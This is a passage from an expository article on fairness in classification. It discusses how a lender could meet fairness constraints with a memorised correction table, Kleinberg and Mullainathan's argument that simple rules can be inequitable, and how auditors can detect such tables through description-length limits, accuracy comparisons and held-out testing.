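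A limit on the number of changed predictions would be a poor substitute. The table with 83 corrections changes 4.2% of predictions on the loan list, fewer than the 6.1% changed by standard post-processing for equal opportunity. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps changes few and also requires them to be explained in terms of understandable concepts. It matched existing methods on fairness and accuracy while changing fewer predictions. The explanation requirement is more useful for ruling out memorised corrections, because a list of 83 people does not explain the changes in terms of concepts.

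### Can simple rules be unfair?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give a reason to be wary of any remedy that favours simple rules. They consider a selection process in which a person's true merit depends only on their features, but members of a disadvantaged group less often have the features that go with high merit. A simple rule specifies values for some features, ignores the rest, and scores everyone with those values at their average merit. Dropping variables or using a small decision tree produces such rules.

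They prove that every such rule that groups together people of different merit can be improved. Some more complex rule does at least as well at every admission rate, on both the average merit of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group, and does strictly better on both at some rates.

Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose the chance to stand out from others with the same grades. If strong essays are rarer in the disadvantaged group, the change also gives the college a reason to hold group membership against applicants, because membership now helps predict the quality of the unread essay. Membership added no information when the college read every essay.

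Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the objection applies directly to fairness methods that avoid overfitting by using simpler models. A strict limit on the complexity of the whole classifier could therefore harm the people it was meant to protect. But the objection does not rule out limiting only the correction's complexity, because the base classifier can remain as complex as the evidence supports.

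The proof improves a simple rule by separating out people with particular features, such as disadvantaged students with excellent essays. The new rule also helps future applicants with those features, so the proof does not specifically support correction tables. Such a change can be short, because specifying one combination of 30 yes-or-no features takes about 30 bits. A limit of a few dozen bits therefore leaves room for one such exception, and a larger limit for several. The theorem also assumes that merit depends only on the recorded features. This is false in the loan example, where people with strong files repay at different rates in the two groups.

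The objection does mean the budget should not be fixed permanently. As the list grows, the same margin of error allows a proportionately longer correction. With good held-out data, a limit on length is largely unnecessary.

### Catching the table with random errors

The table that stores everyone's label and reverses a random 25% of them passes the accuracy limit, and an auditor who sees only its error rates cannot distinguish it from a rule that doesn't use memorised labels. The version with 20% of labels reversed is easier to catch, because its true positive rate in group B is 0.80, while a derived predictor with the same false positive rate of 0.20 can reach at most 0.76. An auditor who can inspect the inputs would catch both versions, because they look up individuals.

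The description-length limit also rules out the table if the lender has to hand over its program. The lender could try to shorten the program by generating decisions from a random seed and searching for one that gives the right rates. It would have to try roughly 2¹⁹⁰ seeds, so writing down the successful one would take about 190 bits, well over the 40-bit limit. A court could reject the table more simply by comparing it with the base classifier, since the table's accuracy on the list is 0.75 and the base classifier's is 0.85.

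An auditor without access to the program can still use the original list if they have good estimates of η. The weights from Dai and colleagues' method give the accuracy that the table's decisions should have if they were made without knowledge of the labels. In group B this is 0.59, but the recorded accuracy is 0.75. Chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.013. However, the estimates must use the same features as the lender. Otherwise, a classifier that used rent records missing from the estimates would also be flagged, even if it had memorised nothing.

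Testing on held-out data exposes the table without requiring the program or an estimate of η, because the base classifier's disparities return for new applicants. The test works only if the lender must commit to its predictions before it learns the outcomes.
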